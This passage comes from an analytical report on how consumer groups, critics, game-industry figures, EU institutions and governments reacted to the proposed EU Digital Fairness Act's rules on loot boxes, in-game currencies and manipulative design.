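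BEUC may have decided that criticising the proposal at this stage would do more harm than good. Industry groups were bound to press Parliament and the Council for weaker rules, and a consumer group that called the text inadequate would have made their work easier. BEUC can still ask sympathetic members of Parliament to propose amendments adding the demands the text left out.

BEUC has another reason to welcome the package: it says the new regulation on consumer protection cooperation would give a larger role to organisations that send alerts to the authorities. This could matter a good deal to national groups, because the authorities' principles on in-game currency followed such an alert. BEUC had called for an update of the cooperation rules jointly with two large business federations, BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce. Better enforcement is therefore one of the few parts of the package with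 some support on both sides, although the fines of up to 6% of turnover may weaken that support.

### Critics who find the proposal too weak

The German newspaper taz published a sceptical commentary on 12 November. Bergt (2026), in *„Digital Fairness Act“ der EU*, welcomes the off switch for endless scrolling, the ban on dark patterns and clear rules for influencers, but thinks these measures won't come close to solving the basic problem. Companies could still track what people do online. A photo caption in the commentary describes the act as, on balance, a gift to business.

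The descriptions of the proposal as "game over" for the industry and a gift to business concern different sources of income. The trade bodies are worried about purchases inside games, while Bergt is thinking of companies that collect data about their users. The proposal would restrict profiling-based advertising only for minors, so a free game funded by targeted advertisements to adults would keep that income. A game that depends on selling card packs might lose its income. "Gift" still seems the wrong word, since companies would gain nothing they don't already have. It makes sense only as a complaint that the proposal lacks the tracking ban Bergt wanted.

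Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the digital rights network EDRi is more appreciative, crediting the Commission's staff with "years of serious work". She calls the blacklist of manipulative designs valuable because it sets clear boundaries. She says existing law often already banned these designs, but authorities needed complex legal assessments to prove it, and the designs spread anyway.

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that the act leaves people to protect themselves, for example with off switches, from practices that companies "deliberately design, test and profit from". She also fears that companies could make the controls annoying to use, as many did with cookie consent. Frustrated users would then blame Brussels, and somebody would propose weakening the rules in the name of simplification. This is speculation, but Video Games Europe had already invoked simplification in its letter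 to the commissioners before the proposal was published.

She also finds the proposal's idea of vulnerability too narrow. Money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can infer these states from people's behaviour. The proposal's new wording on serious misfortune might well cover a player who has just lost a job. It is less likely to cover a player who is tired at two in the morning, although a company that records every login could easily learn that the player buys most at that hour.

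### People in the industry who expected regulation

Some people in the games business blame the industry for at least part of its trouble. The Scottish Games Network accepts that the act overlooks decades of self-regulation, but says that lawmakers eventually step in when an industry leaves a visible gap between its best practice and its most commercial "outliers". It argues that regulators rarely distinguish a predatory casino clone from a thoughtful independent game, and that the industry has no common way to show them the difference.

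In the PocketGamer.biz debate of October 2025, the developer Martine Spaans feared that the coming rules would make good free-to-play games practically impossible in Europe, but she also said that companies "need to do better" at adopting PEGI's code of conduct. Lancaric, despite his criticism, called the act "a wake-up call, not a death sentence" and wanted the industry to take responsibility for fair monetisation before regulators forced it to.

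Lancaric's objections also show what the industry feared before there was a proposed text. He listed a limit of one currency per game, a ban on bundles, 14-day refunds on items that players use up, and a ban on rebalancing games after release. He seems to have had the authorities' principles in mind. Published accounts of the proposal mention none of these four rules. The proposal does include one measure he wanted, clear labels for the odds of random rewards, but not the graduated rules for different age groups that he preferred to blanket bans.

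Nobody outside the Commission knows whether it ever meant to include those four rules, so it is unclear whether lobbying kept them out. But free-to-play companies would keep much more freedom to design their currencies than they had expected a year earlier, though their public statements hardly acknowledge this. Paananen warned in 2025 that tighter currency rules could "deliver a critical blow" to Europe's games business, and his language about the milder 2026 text is only a little calmer.

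Celia Pontin, a policy consultant and former regulator, argued against new legislation. She said broad principles like those in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can keep up with a changing market if authorities explain how to apply them, while detailed rules may not suit every game. The authorities had tried this with their 2025 principles, but reported that many companies changed little. Such guidance works only if companies follow it or authorities can enforce it quickly.

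The industry has a better recent example in the higher labels that PEGI introduced in June for games with paid random items. Steininger (2026) reports in *Paid Random Items* that PEGI began raising the labels of digital-only games already on sale in October. That is quick compared with most legislation. The higher labels give parents a new warning, but they don't stop a 12-year-old who already has the game from buying a card pack.

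### The Commission's replies and the first political positions

The Commission has defended the act mostly in general terms. McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, calls it the most ambitious change to EU consumer law "in a generation", according to Mobilegamer.biz, and the Commission points to its estimate that the act would prevent €13.7 billion in harm a year. BEUC's checklist puts the annual financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more. The Commission's figure includes the value of lost time, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither figure separates out games, so the Commission has no better published figure for players' gains than the industry has for studios' losses.

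Early reports also don't quote a direct answer to "game over". The proposal contains two implicit replies. Petrov describes PEGI labels as one kind of evidence about a game's audience, which contradicts the industry's claim that a label below 18 settles the question. And the Commission's reasons for leaving addictive features on by default, including disruption to business models, are close to those a games company might give.

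The Commission almost certainly knew about the industry's concerns. According to the German trade site GamesWirtschaft, lobbying in Brussels had been intense for months, and Virkkunen was among the guests of honour at the Gamescom trade fair in Cologne in August. In their joint statement of March 2025, the trade bodies had complained about a lack of engagement from the national consumer authorities, not the Commission.

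The members of Parliament who have spoken up want stricter rules. Katarina Barley, Kim van Sparrentak and Kathleen Van Brempt criticise the off switches. The Danish member Christel Schaldemose led work on Parliament's 2025 resolution about protecting minors online. Her draft, described in *European Consumer Summit 2025*, asked for a ban on loot boxes, in-app currencies and both kinds of paid advantage in any game that minors were likely to access. That would cover far more games than the Commission's test of whether a game is directed at minors, and it would leave parents no say over currencies.

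Parliament adopted the resolution by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. In it, Parliament said that the Digital Fairness Act should address loot boxes and in-app currencies. Schaldemose wants the resolution to guide the negotiations. Given that majority, the industry will probably struggle to have the rules for minors deleted, but the resolution is not binding, and members may be more cautious when studios in their own countries are at stake. All four critics also belong to the Social Democrats or the Greens, while the largest group is the centre-right European People's Party.

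Spain's government took a position early, asking in an informal paper of 2 June 2026 for "clear safeguards" for minors and limits on exploitative monetisation such as loot boxes and pay-to-win, according to Agence Europe's *Spain wants "clear safeguards" for minors in future Digital Fairness Act*. The proposed Act broadly does what Spain wanted. To pass in the Council, it would normally need the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

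A separate player campaign, Stop Killing Games, gathered more than a million signatures for a law to keep purchased games playable. After that attempt failed, the campaign turned to amending the Digital Fairness Act, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). It could bring the negotiations far more public attention than in-game price labels would, but a duty to keep games playable would give publishers another reason to fight the act.

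The British trade body Ukie has asked its own government not to follow the EU. It argues that blanket restrictions take decisions away from parents and that the act would undermine PEGI, which it calls "gold-standard". Three weeks later, on 4 December, the British government published its survey of children's loot box spending and said it was stepping up pressure on the industry. In the statements that Mobilegamer.biz quotes, Supercell and King don't announce any changes to their games in response to the proposal. They have little reason to do so while Parliament and the Council can still rewrite the rules.
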